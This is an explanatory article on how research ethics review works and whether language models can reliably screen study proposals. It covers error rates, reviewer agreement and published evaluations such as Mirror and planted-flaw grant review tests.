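# Can language models reliably screen research proposals for safety and ethics risks?

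## What research review does and which jobs a model could take

Before a study on people begins, a committee outside the research team usually has to read and approve the research proposal, a written plan with attachments such as consent forms and questionnaires. Other groups review proposals for work with dangerous microbes, or proposals that need funding. Reviewers look for harm that the work could do to participants, the public or the environment, and they can ask for changes or reject the proposal.

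*Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes understaffed ethics review offices, submissions with missing documents, and committees that have no searchable record of their past decisions. Seah says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that some American offices consist of one person. Several universities have therefore begun to try screening proposals with language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Screening is a first reading to decide which proposals need closer review and why.

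### Who reviews research, and for what

Research on people is reviewed by an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US and a research ethics committee in most other countries. The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, appear in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants are chosen fairly. It also checks informed consent, privacy and, where appropriate, the plan for monitoring incoming data for signs of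 harm.

Under the same rules, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A study whose volunteers are treated impeccably could therefore meet every criterion on the board's list even if it yields instructions for making a virus spread faster. This is one reason life-science research has its own reviewers. A biosafety committee checks whether a laboratory can safely contain the organisms and genetic material it plans to handle. A dual-use panel reviews research that has a good purpose but could also help someone cause serious harm, even if the laboratory is safe. At some institutions the same people do both reviews.

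Funders review proposals before awarding money, mostly to judge scientific merit. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization report on ethics oversight, suggests that funders also judge applications partly on whether the applicants identify risks and propose ways to reduce them, and that they write ethical requirements into funding agreements. The guidelines in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bar European Research Council reviewers from having an AI system summarise a proposal or assess its merit, even on their own computer with no data leaving it. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or to look up background on the topic.

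AI conferences review research last, after the work is finished. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors fill in a checklist that covers the risks to participants, whether the authors disclosed those risks, and whether an ethics committee approved the study. Authors can arrive at their answers about ethics approval in very different ways. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) included a survey of physicians, and a Harvard Medical School board ruled that the study did not qualify as human subjects research. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two unpaid labmates volunteered to assess model outputs, and the authors themselves considered formal review unnecessary. Both answers may well be right, but in the second case the people who made the decision stood to save time by skipping review. A good deal of AI research also has no human participants, so the Common Rule does not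 require a board to review it.

### Three routes through an ethics committee

Even when a study has participants, someone must first decide whether it counts as research on human subjects. In the US, this depends on whether the project is a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge, and whether the researchers interact with living people or use identifiable private information about them. Some institutions let researchers make this decision themselves. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *We heard you! NR/NHSR Self-Certification Tool Pilot* (2026) invites researchers to try a tool for certifying that their own project falls outside the rules. The Common Rule also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for its own study may have no duty under it to seek review.

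Studies that fall under the rules take one of three routes, depending mainly on whether they pose more than minimal risk. A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is neither more likely nor greater than what people meet in daily life or in a routine examination.

*Exemption* is the lightest route. HHS lists eight exempt categories, including ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, brief and harmless behavioural experiments with adults, and some reuse of existing data. Many institutions still have someone read exempt proposals. At CSU Bakersfield, a public university in California, a staff coordinator handles them, and exempt review is typically the fastest kind.

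*Expedited review* covers minimal-risk studies of types on an official list, and minor changes to already approved studies. The chair or one or more experienced board members read the proposal. They can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. At CSU Bakersfield, two members do the review, which usually takes two to three weeks. The university's examples of eligible research include collecting blood samples by finger stick.

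*Full committee review* covers the remaining studies. CSU Bakersfield gives research on illegal behaviour and research involving children as examples. A majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. The waiting time depends largely on when the board next meets.

The route therefore determines how many people read a proposal and how closely they read it. Other countries use different criteria to assign routes, and boards within one country apply the criteria inconsistently. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that very similar studies can end up on different routes.

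### Four jobs for a model

Suppose a university team wants to test a mood-tracking app on 300 pupils aged 13 to 17. Half use it for eight weeks, and the other half get it afterwards. Every evening, the app prompts pupils to report how they feel and whether they have thought about self-harm. One of the researchers is a paid adviser to the start-up that stores the answers. The team has ticked "exempt" on the application form because the pupils only answer survey questions.

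**Checking completeness.** The model compares the submission with a list of required documents. *IRB Reviewer Summary & Checklist for eProtocol Submissions* (Liwag, 2025) gives a typical list: training certificates for the investigators, conflict-of-interest information, consent documents and copies of any questionnaires. For the app trial, the model would report only that the adviser's conflict-of-interest form is missing. If the model misses a gap, the result is usually some weeks of correspondence once a person notices. At worst nobody notices, and the committee never learns who pays the adviser. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) offers researchers a tool called IRBY, which reads the form and all attachments before submission and points out incomplete sections.

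**Checking against written rules** means testing whether the documents comply, once all of them are present. The team plans to collect consent from the pupils alone, through a tick-box in the app. But Subpart D, the HHS protections for children, generally requires a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. A useful output names the requirement and the passage that breaks it. The documents also have to agree with each other. If the consent form promises that answers stay at the university but the study plan sends them to the start-up, the model should quote both sentences. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* (2025) announces a tool that looks for major inconsistencies in draft applications. UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025) describes a University of California, San Francisco, project to flag compliance gaps in research regulated by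 the US Food and Drug Administration. If the model and the committee both miss such a problem, families sign up on false information and the university breaks federal rules.

**Spotting problems that need judgement.** The safety section of the app proposal has a research assistant download the answers every Monday. The section is complete, and no rule sets how often someone must check the answers. But a 14-year-old who reports thoughts of self-harm on a Friday night would wait until Monday for a response. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* lists distress and emergency responses among the possible concerns with AI products, along with privacy and inappropriate reliance. A reader still has to work out that a weekly download is too slow for this question and this age group. The output would be a paragraph of argument, perhaps with a remedy such as an automatic crisis-line message and a same-day call.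 Missing the problem could lead to a death. Other points are more arguable, such as whether daily questions about low mood make it worse, or whether pupils feel free to refuse when their own teacher recruits them.

A model could **decide which proposals skip closer review**, assigning each one to one of the three routes and giving a reason. "Exempt" is the wrong route for the app trial because the survey exemption doesn't cover surveys of children. For research with children, HHS limits that exemption to educational tests and observing public behaviour without taking part. A model that accepted the team's tick for "exempt" would send the proposal to a single coordinator. If the coordinator trusted the model, the consent problem and the Monday download would also get through, because the people most likely to object would never see them.

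Intake classification seems riskier than completeness checks, although Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, a director of regulatory affairs whom Kusterbeck interviewed, counts both as low-risk administrative tasks. Classification is clerical when a study plainly fits a category, but deciding whether a study poses "no more than minimal risk" takes judgement, and a study wrongly classified that way misses the reviewers who would have corrected the error. Appalachian State's tool suggests whether an application may be exempt, but the IRB office makes the final decision.

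The tools at Birmingham and Appalachian State serve researchers who are preparing a submission. It is unclear how many committees use models to help them read submissions. Seah told Kusterbeck in late 2025 that boards were not yet doing so, but WHO thinks some committees or members probably already use commercial models not designed for ethics review.

### How a model reads a proposal

A person first writes a prompt that tells the model what to do, such as list every place where the consent form and the study plan disagree, and quote both. The prompt also includes the text of the proposal and the rules the model should apply. If there are too many rules and past decisions to include, a retrieval system selects the relevant ones. It converts each stored passage into a row of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then adds the passages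 closest in meaning to the issue under review to the prompt. The model writes its verdict one word or piece of a word at a time, with each choice depending on all the text before it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, first on the general literature of ethics review and then on one institution's policies and decisions. They advise using a low "temperature", a setting that reduces randomness in the choice of words, and want the model to give reasons and evidence for its comments. They call for pilot studies to find out whether this design works.

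Each of these steps can fail without the verdict showing it. A scanned consent form may reach the model as an empty page. Retrieval may fetch last year's policy, or the model may cite a rule that does not exist. Using a model may also disclose the proposal to outsiders. The ERC treats uploading a proposal to an online tool such as ChatGPT as a breach of confidentiality, and Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* warns that AI tools may expose sensitive human, animal and biosafety information. A smaller model on the institution's own servers reduces this risk, though it may be less capable.

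### Counting the errors

A written verdict has to be converted to a yes or no before it can be scored. A flag is a statement that a proposal has a particular problem. A false alarm is a flag for a problem that isn't real, and a miss is a real problem that gets no flag. The table shows invented results for 1,000 proposals and one kind of serious problem.

| | Problem is real | No such problem | Total |
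|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 (misses) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all proposals that have the problem, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the model flags, 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of sound proposals that it does not flag, 855 of 950, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flags that point to a real problem, 45 of 140, or 32%. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the model is right on 90% of sound proposals and 90% of faulty ones.

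The low base rate explains this. Sound proposals are so numerous that a small error rate among them yields more flags than all the real problems together. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

If only 1% of proposals had the problem, the same model would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 8%. Precision in a test where half the proposals were faulty is therefore a poor guide to precision in an office where few are. Accuracy is misleading too, because a model that never flagged anything would be correct on 95% of the proposals in the table but would find none of the problems.

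"Reliable" means something different for each of the four jobs. A completeness check is reliable if its list of missing items is nearly always right, which a clerk can confirm in minutes. For a rule check, the model must also cite the rule now in force and give the same answer when rerun on the same text. When the job needs judgement, catching serious problems matters most, but committee members will stop reading the flags if too many are false alarms, and experienced reviewers often disagree about which problems deserve a flag. If the model misses a problem in such a job, the committee is no worse off than without the model, provided members read as carefully as before. WHO warns that they may defer to the model instead.

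The row of unflagged proposals is the one that matters for deciding whether to skip closer review. Of the 860 proposals the model did not flag, 5 had the problem, or about one in 170. An institution could tolerate that rate if the five only lacked training certificates, but not if they were studies like the app trial, with nobody reading the answers until Monday.

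## How consistent human reviewers are and how to test a model against them

Counting a model's misses and false alarms requires a reference standard, which is a set of correct answers about which proposals really have a problem. Ethics committees that read the same proposal often disagree, sometimes about whether the study may go ahead at all, so how often a model agrees with a committee is an imperfect measure of its accuracy.

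### Committees that read the same protocol

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published an early experiment on the consistency of institutional review boards (IRBs) in 1982. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, they sent three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. Every protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same defects. The chair of one board later replied that judging scientific design was not a board's job, so some of the disagreement was about a board's role.

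Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 UK committees without revealing that it was part of a comparison. The application was for a real trial of whether to pause or continue milk feeds for premature babies during blood transfusions, both of which hospitals already did. Babies would be enrolled unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because of the opt-out consent. One of the three called it "recruitment without consent", while other committees raised no concern. The committees agreed much more on other points. All 12 accepted the use of electronic patient records, and ten objected to a passage suggesting that babies might be safer inside the trial than outside it. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part in such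 an exercise, so the 12 may not be typical.

Boards also disagree about how closely to review a study. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a study of hospital infections that Larson's group ran at 68 hospitals. The study qualified for expedited review under federal criteria, but 14 hospitals treated it as exempt and 12 sent it to the full board. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports that 12 of 14 boards gave a quality-improvement study expedited review and two reviewed it at a full board meeting. Eleven of the 14 required documented consent.

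Boards have disagreed about consent in other studies too. *Variability in IRBs regarding parental acceptance of passive consent* (2014) describes a children's study in which 26 centres applied to their boards and 16 boards approved the proposed opt-out recruitment. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that in the international PARITY study, 44 of 60 sites had a board that would allow researchers to waive consent, and 16 did not. Some of the variation between PARITY sites may come from national rules, which a model would have to take into account.

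A more worrying case is a board that approves a protocol it should reject. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reported on an undercover test of three boards with a fake protocol. According to American Medical News (2009), two boards rejected it, with comments such as "awful" and "a piece of junk". The third, a commercial board in Colorado, approved it unanimously.

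Thomas Harter, who chairs a board, told Kusterbeck (2025) that most inconsistencies between boards probably arise because members review protocols beyond their expertise. Kusterbeck's article, *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, also reports on a study of the written procedures and other review materials of 36 boards. Only 10% of these materials mentioned controlling for confounders, outside factors that can make a treatment look as if it caused a result. New kinds of research make the inconsistency worse. Sara Huston, a geneticist who joined a board, recalled that in the 2010s some boards were too lenient about genomic data and others too protective, but said that they now handle it fairly consistently.

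A tester should treat these disagreements differently depending on their cause. Larson's 26 hospitals chose a route that did not fit the federal criteria, so a model that copied them would repeat their mistakes. The correct answer in that case should come from the criteria. The nine committees that approved opt-out consent for the feeding trial and the three that rejected it disagreed about values, and neither group made a factual error. A test that marks "reject" as wrong because most committees approved penalises the model for a position that a quarter of them took. It would be better to record the split and check whether the model raises the issue of consent.

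The split also limits what "agreement with humans" can mean. The 12 committees form 66 possible pairs, and 39 of those pairs (59%) reached the same final decision. A program that approved everything without reading it would have agreed with nine of the 12 committees (75%), a higher rate than the committees' average agreement with each other. A model that perfectly imitated one of the three dissenting committees would have disagreed with nine of the other 11.

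### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is especially misleading when reviewers flag few proposals. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 proposals and each flags 10, with 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%.

Now suppose that each had picked 10 proposals at random. The chance that both flag a given proposal is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both pass it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree 82% of the time with no judgement involved. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points that the reviewers achieved:

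kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

If the two reviewers had flagged entirely different proposals, they would still have agreed on 80% of all proposals. Kappa would then be −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

A kappa between a model and a committee member means little without the kappa between two members on the same proposals. A model that reaches 0.4 is doing badly if two members reach 0.8 with each other, but if they reach 0.44, the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Kappa also doesn't show who is right, and it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If the second reviewer's 10 flags were all correct and covered every problem, the first reviewer would have missed half the problems, and for screening that sensitivity of 50% matters more than the kappa of 0.44.

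### When rejecting everything is more accurate

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, October 2026) shows how large the gap between accuracy and usefulness can be. Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, on only the titles and abstracts of all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. In one method, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. In the other two, it compared papers in pairs, and Huang and Zhou turned the results into a ranking with either the Elo system from chess or a Swiss tournament.

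Huang and Zhou counted a paper as acceptable if its human reviewers gave it an average score of at least 6. Of the papers, 59.5% fell short, so a program that rejected every paper would be right that often. None of the three methods did better. When Huang and Zhou used the conference's actual decisions instead, direct rating beat rejecting every paper by 0.3 percentage points. Under the score-based rule, the best method reached a kappa of 0.112, while a single human reviewer, compared with the average of the paper's other reviewers, reached 0.341.

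Part of the problem was that the model gave nearly every paper at least a 6. Direct rating therefore caught only 0.5% of the papers that fell short, and its kappa was 0.004. Kappa rose to 0.112 when Huang and Zhou moved the cut-off so that the method rejected 59.5% of papers. The model's ranking had contained some information that the original cut-off discarded. An ethics office that asks a model for risk scores will face the same difficulty. It should choose the cut-off using one set of proposals and measure errors on another, or it will overestimate how well the cut-off works.

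The choice of test papers also affected the results. The Elo method had a kappa of 0.267 on a sample of 232 papers spread across the whole range of scores, but only 0.076 on the full pool, where many papers are borderline. A test made up of clearly unacceptable and clearly acceptable proposals would probably overstate a screening model's performance in the same way.

Disagreement among the human reviewers explains some, but not most, of the poor results. Even a perfect judge of quality can't exactly match noisy human scores. Statisticians estimate the highest correlation such a judge could expect as the square root of the scores' reliability. The average score from about four ICLR reviewers has a reliability of 0.663, which gives a ceiling of about 0.81. The best method on the full pool reached a correlation of 0.204.

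These results concern the quality of finished papers, which doesn't indicate how hazardous the research is. An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous could be excellent science. Results from GPT-4o-mini also don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. The study is useful here mainly because it shows why any accuracy figure should be reported beside the do-nothing baseline.

### Where the correct answers come from

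A tester can check a model's judgments against past committee decisions, new expert reviews of the proposals, flaws deliberately added to sound proposals, or harm that later occurred. Each of these standards misses some errors.

Past decisions are a convenient test because the committee already has them. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, suggest comparing a model's reasoning and output with a board's earlier decisions on similar cases. They also concede that these records may contain historical blind spots, which a model could learn. If the committee missed a problem, the test would mark a model correct for missing it too and count a false alarm against a model that found it. A 1996 federal review, summarised by the National Academies, gives some evidence of how common such misses might be. It covered 125 approved and funded studies on people. Reviewers rated their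 ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious), and 14% of the studies got a 4 or 5.

The final decision is also a crude label. At one teaching hospital in the 1980s, the board deferred 7.7% of 168 new protocols over a year and rejected none. Almost all the useful detail was in its comments, which it attached to 64% of the protocols. The committee may also have approved a different text from the one the model reads. One of Gale and colleagues' committees first wrote that opt-out consent did not seem ethical, then accepted it after the researchers sent more evidence. If a model reads the original application and flags the consent process, scoring it against the final approval would count that flag as an error, even though the committee had raised the same point. The committee's first letter to the researchers is a better standard than its final decision, and the model should see exactly what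 the committee saw when it wrote that letter.

New expert annotation can catch problems the original committee missed. At least two experts should read each proposal and list its problems before seeing the model's output, so that it doesn't influence them. This is expensive, and the experts may miss the same problems. If they only mark the model's flags as right or wrong, the test measures precision but cannot show which problems the model missed.

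Expert lists are also incomplete. In a study of grant review discussed below, Thorne and colleagues broke reviews by people and by models into claims. Most claims appeared in only one review, but only about 2% contradicted another reviewer's. A model's flag that appears on no expert's list may therefore still be correct, and someone has to check it against the proposal before counting it as a false alarm.

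A tester who plants flaws in a proposal knows at least one correct answer for certain. The tester can also plant dangerous problems that rarely appear in real submissions. But testers can only plant flaws they can imagine, and a clumsy edit may be easier to find than a real mistake, which tends to fit smoothly into the rest of the proposal. The original proposal may also have problems that nobody noticed.

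Later harm is the slowest standard to apply and the most dependent on luck, although it seems the most objective because the purpose of review is to prevent harm. In the school app trial, staff would read reports of suicidal thoughts only on Mondays. If no pupil reported any on a Friday, the study would be recorded as safe, and a model that flagged the delay would seem to have been wrong. Conversely, a participant may suffer a reaction that no reader could have foreseen. The data also omit dangerous proposals that committees handled well, because studies that were rejected or made safe cause no harm. Well-known disasters are poor test cases because accounts of them were probably in the model's training data, and it may have memorized how they ended.

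Past files corrected by an expert will often be enough to test a model that checks proposals for completeness or compliance with rules. When the task needs judgement, planting flaws in proposals is the practical way to measure how often the model misses known kinds of problem. Experts need to read proposals afresh to find other kinds of misses. Records of harm are most useful as a source of ideas for which flaws to plant.

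### Planted flaws in six UK grant proposals

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, published a detailed example of the method in March 2026. They took six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK funder, all from one computer science school. The proposals were unpublished, which made it unlikely that the model had seen them in training. The researchers then designed 42 defects of six kinds:

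- **Funding:** budgets that are too high or too low, or costs with no justification.
- **Timeline:** work squeezed into an unrealistic period, or milestones in an illogical order.
- **Competency:** key staff removed or replaced, or weaker evidence of the team's skills.
- **Alignment:** a mismatch between the proposal and the funder's call for applications.
- **Clarity:** unexplained acronyms, vague methods or missing background.
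- **Impact:** irrelevant partners, or missing short-term or long-term outcomes.

The reviewer was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It ran on the university's own isolated machines for confidentiality, which an ethics office might also require. Thorne and colleagues tried three set-ups. In the single pass, the model read the whole proposal at once, along with the review guidelines and the funding call. In the section-by-section review, it assessed the scientific plan, the team, the resources and the ethics section separately. The third was a "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst, an ethics assessor and a sceptic about methods. They wrote separate reviews and ranked each other's, and a chair combined the results.

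Three other language models then judged by majority vote whether each review had criticised the planted defect or an obvious consequence of it. The researchers compared the models' judgments with a person's on 50 reviews. Two of the models matched the person every time, and the third had a kappa of 0.57.

Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the defects. The table gives the share of reviews that clearly identified the defect, calculated from the published counts without partial credit.

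| Kind of defect | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Competency | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Alignment | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| All | 15% | 28% | 14% |

Reading in sections helped with every kind of defect. The council, which was meant to imitate an expert panel, used far more computation than the single pass but did no better. With partial credit, the average scores were 0.29 for reading in sections and 0.17 for each of the council and the single pass.

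The model may have done relatively well on alignment because Thorne and colleagues made those changes in the funder's call, not in the proposal. They suspect that the model had seen many such calls in training and noticed that the altered ones looked odd. No review picked up the acronym changes. They think the model worked out the missing meaning from context and so did not treat it as a defect. If they are right, this is worrying for safety review, where the defect is often something the proposal leaves out. If a safety section never says who reads the pupils' answers, a model that fills in a plausible answer will not flag the gap.

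None of the 42 defects concerned ethics or safety, so the 21.2% does not measure how often the model misses hazards. The model did raise ethical points, such as data protection law and environmental sustainability, while the human reviewers mostly confirmed in general terms that the arrangements were adequate. The study also used one small model and six proposals, and a larger or newer model might find much more.

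The detection rates also don't account for false alarms, and a reviewer who complains about everything will catch more planted defects. The section-by-section reviews gave scores about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale than the other set-ups, and about 48% of their claims were negative, compared with 17% of the human reviewers' claims. A tester can check whether indiscriminate complaints raised the detection rate by counting how often the same complaint appears in reviews of the unaltered proposal.

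An ethics office could apply this to a version of the app trial in which staff check answers every evening. It would make two altered copies, one in which staff check only on Mondays and one with a harmless change, such as a different day for the team's meetings. A useful model flags the Monday check and raises no safety objection to the other two versions. The office should give the model each version in a separate session, so that it can't find the flaw by comparing them.

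### How many hazardous proposals a test needs

Suppose a model finds the problem in all of 20 hazardous proposals. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If the model really missed a share *p* of such proposals, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 20 proposals,

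(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A model that misses one hazardous proposal in seven would therefore still get a perfect score on a 20-proposal test about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 hazardous proposals with no misses, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If the model misses one, the tester needs 473. When the model misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which gives 15% for 20 proposals and 1% for 300.

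Real submissions will rarely include 300 cases of a given problem. If 5% of proposals have the problem, an office would have to review about 6,000 to find that many, and someone would have to identify them correctly. This is the strongest practical reason to plant flaws in test proposals.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the model will screen later. Planting 42 defects in each of six proposals gives 252 altered versions, but these provide much less evidence than 252 separate proposals would, because they share six research plans and one academic field. Testers also can't pool very different hazards. If a model finds 290 missing consent forms and 10 unsafe drug doses, the test provides strong evidence about its ability to detect missing consent forms but little about its ability to detect unsafe doses.

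The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. One of the three boards the GAO tested approved a terrible protocol, which shows that this can happen but not how often. The result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### Whether the verdict stays the same

A model may flag a problem in a proposal on one run and pass the same proposal on the next, because it chooses words partly at random. Thorne and colleagues had each set-up score the same proposals repeatedly, then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between proposals. The share was 0.50 for the section-by-section reviews, 0.14 for the single pass and 0.11 for the council, so differences between proposals' scores in the last two set-ups were mostly noise.

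Newer models are much stronger, but they are not perfectly consistent even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also measured how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

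These numbers do not apply directly to research review, which the exam did not test. The researchers also picked questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. On families of text-only questions, the top nine models still got all 16 answers right only 83% to 97% of the time. The image errors give an ethics office reason to test scanned forms and flow charts separately. Thorne and colleagues avoided this problem by converting timeline charts into text tables before the model read them.

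On average, about half of the shortfall in Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. An office that tests a model by repeating the same prompt would find only the second kind of error, because a model that overlooks the same missing parental permission every time would look perfectly consistent.

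Rewording helps find such cases. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants. A tester should therefore change names, the order of sections and other details that don't affect safety, and see whether the verdict changes. The model's settings should stay the same during the test and afterwards, because they can change the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strictest measure rose from 35.3% to 67.6% when Kelly and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from low to maximum.

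An office could also run the model several times on each proposal and act on any flag. Suppose each run catches a certain problem with probability 80% and raises a false alarm on a sound proposal with probability 10%. If the runs were independent, at least one of three would catch the problem 99% of the time, but 27% of sound proposals would get at least one false alarm. Real runs are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, and repeating the run would not catch a problem that the model misses every time.

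## Checking studies on people for rule breaches and ethical problems

When a proposal breaks a written rule, an expert can point to the rule and the sentence that breaks it, so testers can count fairly exactly how many breaches a model catches and misses. Scoring models on problems that need judgement is much harder, and most published results on these problems show only that models write sensible comments.

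### How Mirror turns regulations into single checks

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and its Zhongshan Hospital built Mirror, a rule checker with two modes (Ding, Shi and colleagues, *Mirror*, 2026). One handles expedited review of minimal-risk studies, and the other simulates a committee. The expedited mode uses a list of rules that the software prepares before any proposal arrives.

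The software cuts regulations and guidelines into clauses and extracts each separate obligation. Several documents often contain the same obligation in different words, so it groups obligations with similar embeddings and merges each group into one rule. Every rule ends up with four parts. In the school app trial, the researchers planned to ask only the pupils for consent. The rule they would break could look like this:

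- **Condition:** the participants are children
- **Subject:** the researcher
- **Duty word:** must
- **Action:** obtain a parent's permission

Ding and colleagues report that a rule's condition causes the most errors, so experts correct it by hand. Real conditions have exceptions. For example, American committees can waive parental permission for some studies, and a rule without that exception would wrongly flag each of those studies.

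Mirror identifies the kind of research a proposal describes, such as a biomedical experiment or a social and behavioural study, and the parties involved, such as investigators, participants and institutions. It then keeps every rule for that kind of research and those parties. Many retrieval systems would keep only the few rules whose wording is most similar to the proposal's. Ding and colleagues rejected this approach because missing a rule that applies is worse than checking one that doesn't. In the app trial, matching by wording could also miss the rule that matters, because that rule is about parents and the proposal may never mention them.

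For each rule, Mirror searches the application for the 20 passages closest in meaning, reranks them with a second model and keeps the best five. EthicsLLM, a language model that the group trained for research ethics, reads the rule and the five passages. It gives a verdict on whether the proposal complies, with a reason and references to the passages. The final report summarizes the main risks and lists the verdict on every rule in an appendix, so a committee member can check any verdict against the application.

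Some failures of this design would be hard to notice from the report. If Mirror misclassifies the research at the start, it checks the wrong set of rules. Five passages are enough when a single sentence breaks a rule, but many breaches are omissions or contradictions between two documents. In the app trial, EthicsLLM might receive the consent form's promise that answers stay at the university but not the passage about sending them to the start-up. The expedited mode would also never check the weekly download, because it breaks no written rule.

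### Results on 100 real dossiers

Ding and colleagues tested the expedited mode on 100 real, anonymized research dossiers. Experts had marked which rules each dossier broke, where, and why. The comparison included three general models: Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba; DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model; and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each first reviewed the dossiers unaided, then worked inside Mirror with the same rules and passages as EthicsLLM.

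| Model | Sensitivity, unaided | Precision, unaided | Sensitivity, inside Mirror | Precision, inside Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 18% | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 33% | 46% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% | 63% | 68% |
| EthicsLLM | – | – | 94% | 76% |

EthicsLLM's percentages correspond to catching 68 of 72 breaches and raising 21 false alarms. With so few breaches, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%.

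EthicsLLM is Qwen3-8B with further training on about 41,000 questions and answers about research ethics, so the table separates the effect of the training from the effect of the rules. Mirror's rules and passages raised Qwen3-8B's sensitivity from 12% to 55%, and the training raised it to 94%. GPT-4.1's row is more relevant to an institution that can't train its own model. Even when given the right rules, GPT-4.1 missed more than a third of the breaches.

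The general models would probably perform better in practice than they did in the unaided tests, where they had to rely on what they had learned about the rules in training. An ethics office would at least paste its own policy into the prompt.

About three in four of EthicsLLM's flags were correct, which staff could probably accept. But breaches were common in these dossiers, averaging about 0.7 per dossier. If they were a fifth as common in another office and Mirror still raised 21 false alarms per 100 dossiers, precision would fall from 76% to about 39%. The individual checks are already very accurate. If 200 rules applied to each dossier, for instance, 21 false alarms per 100 dossiers would mean one error in every 950 checks where the researchers had obeyed the rule. A system that checks every rule needs that accuracy because even rare errors add up over so many checks.

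Most of the dossiers described fairly standard life-science studies. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not properly cover high-risk clinical trials, studies at several centres, or sensitive social and behavioural research. The app trial would belong to the last group.

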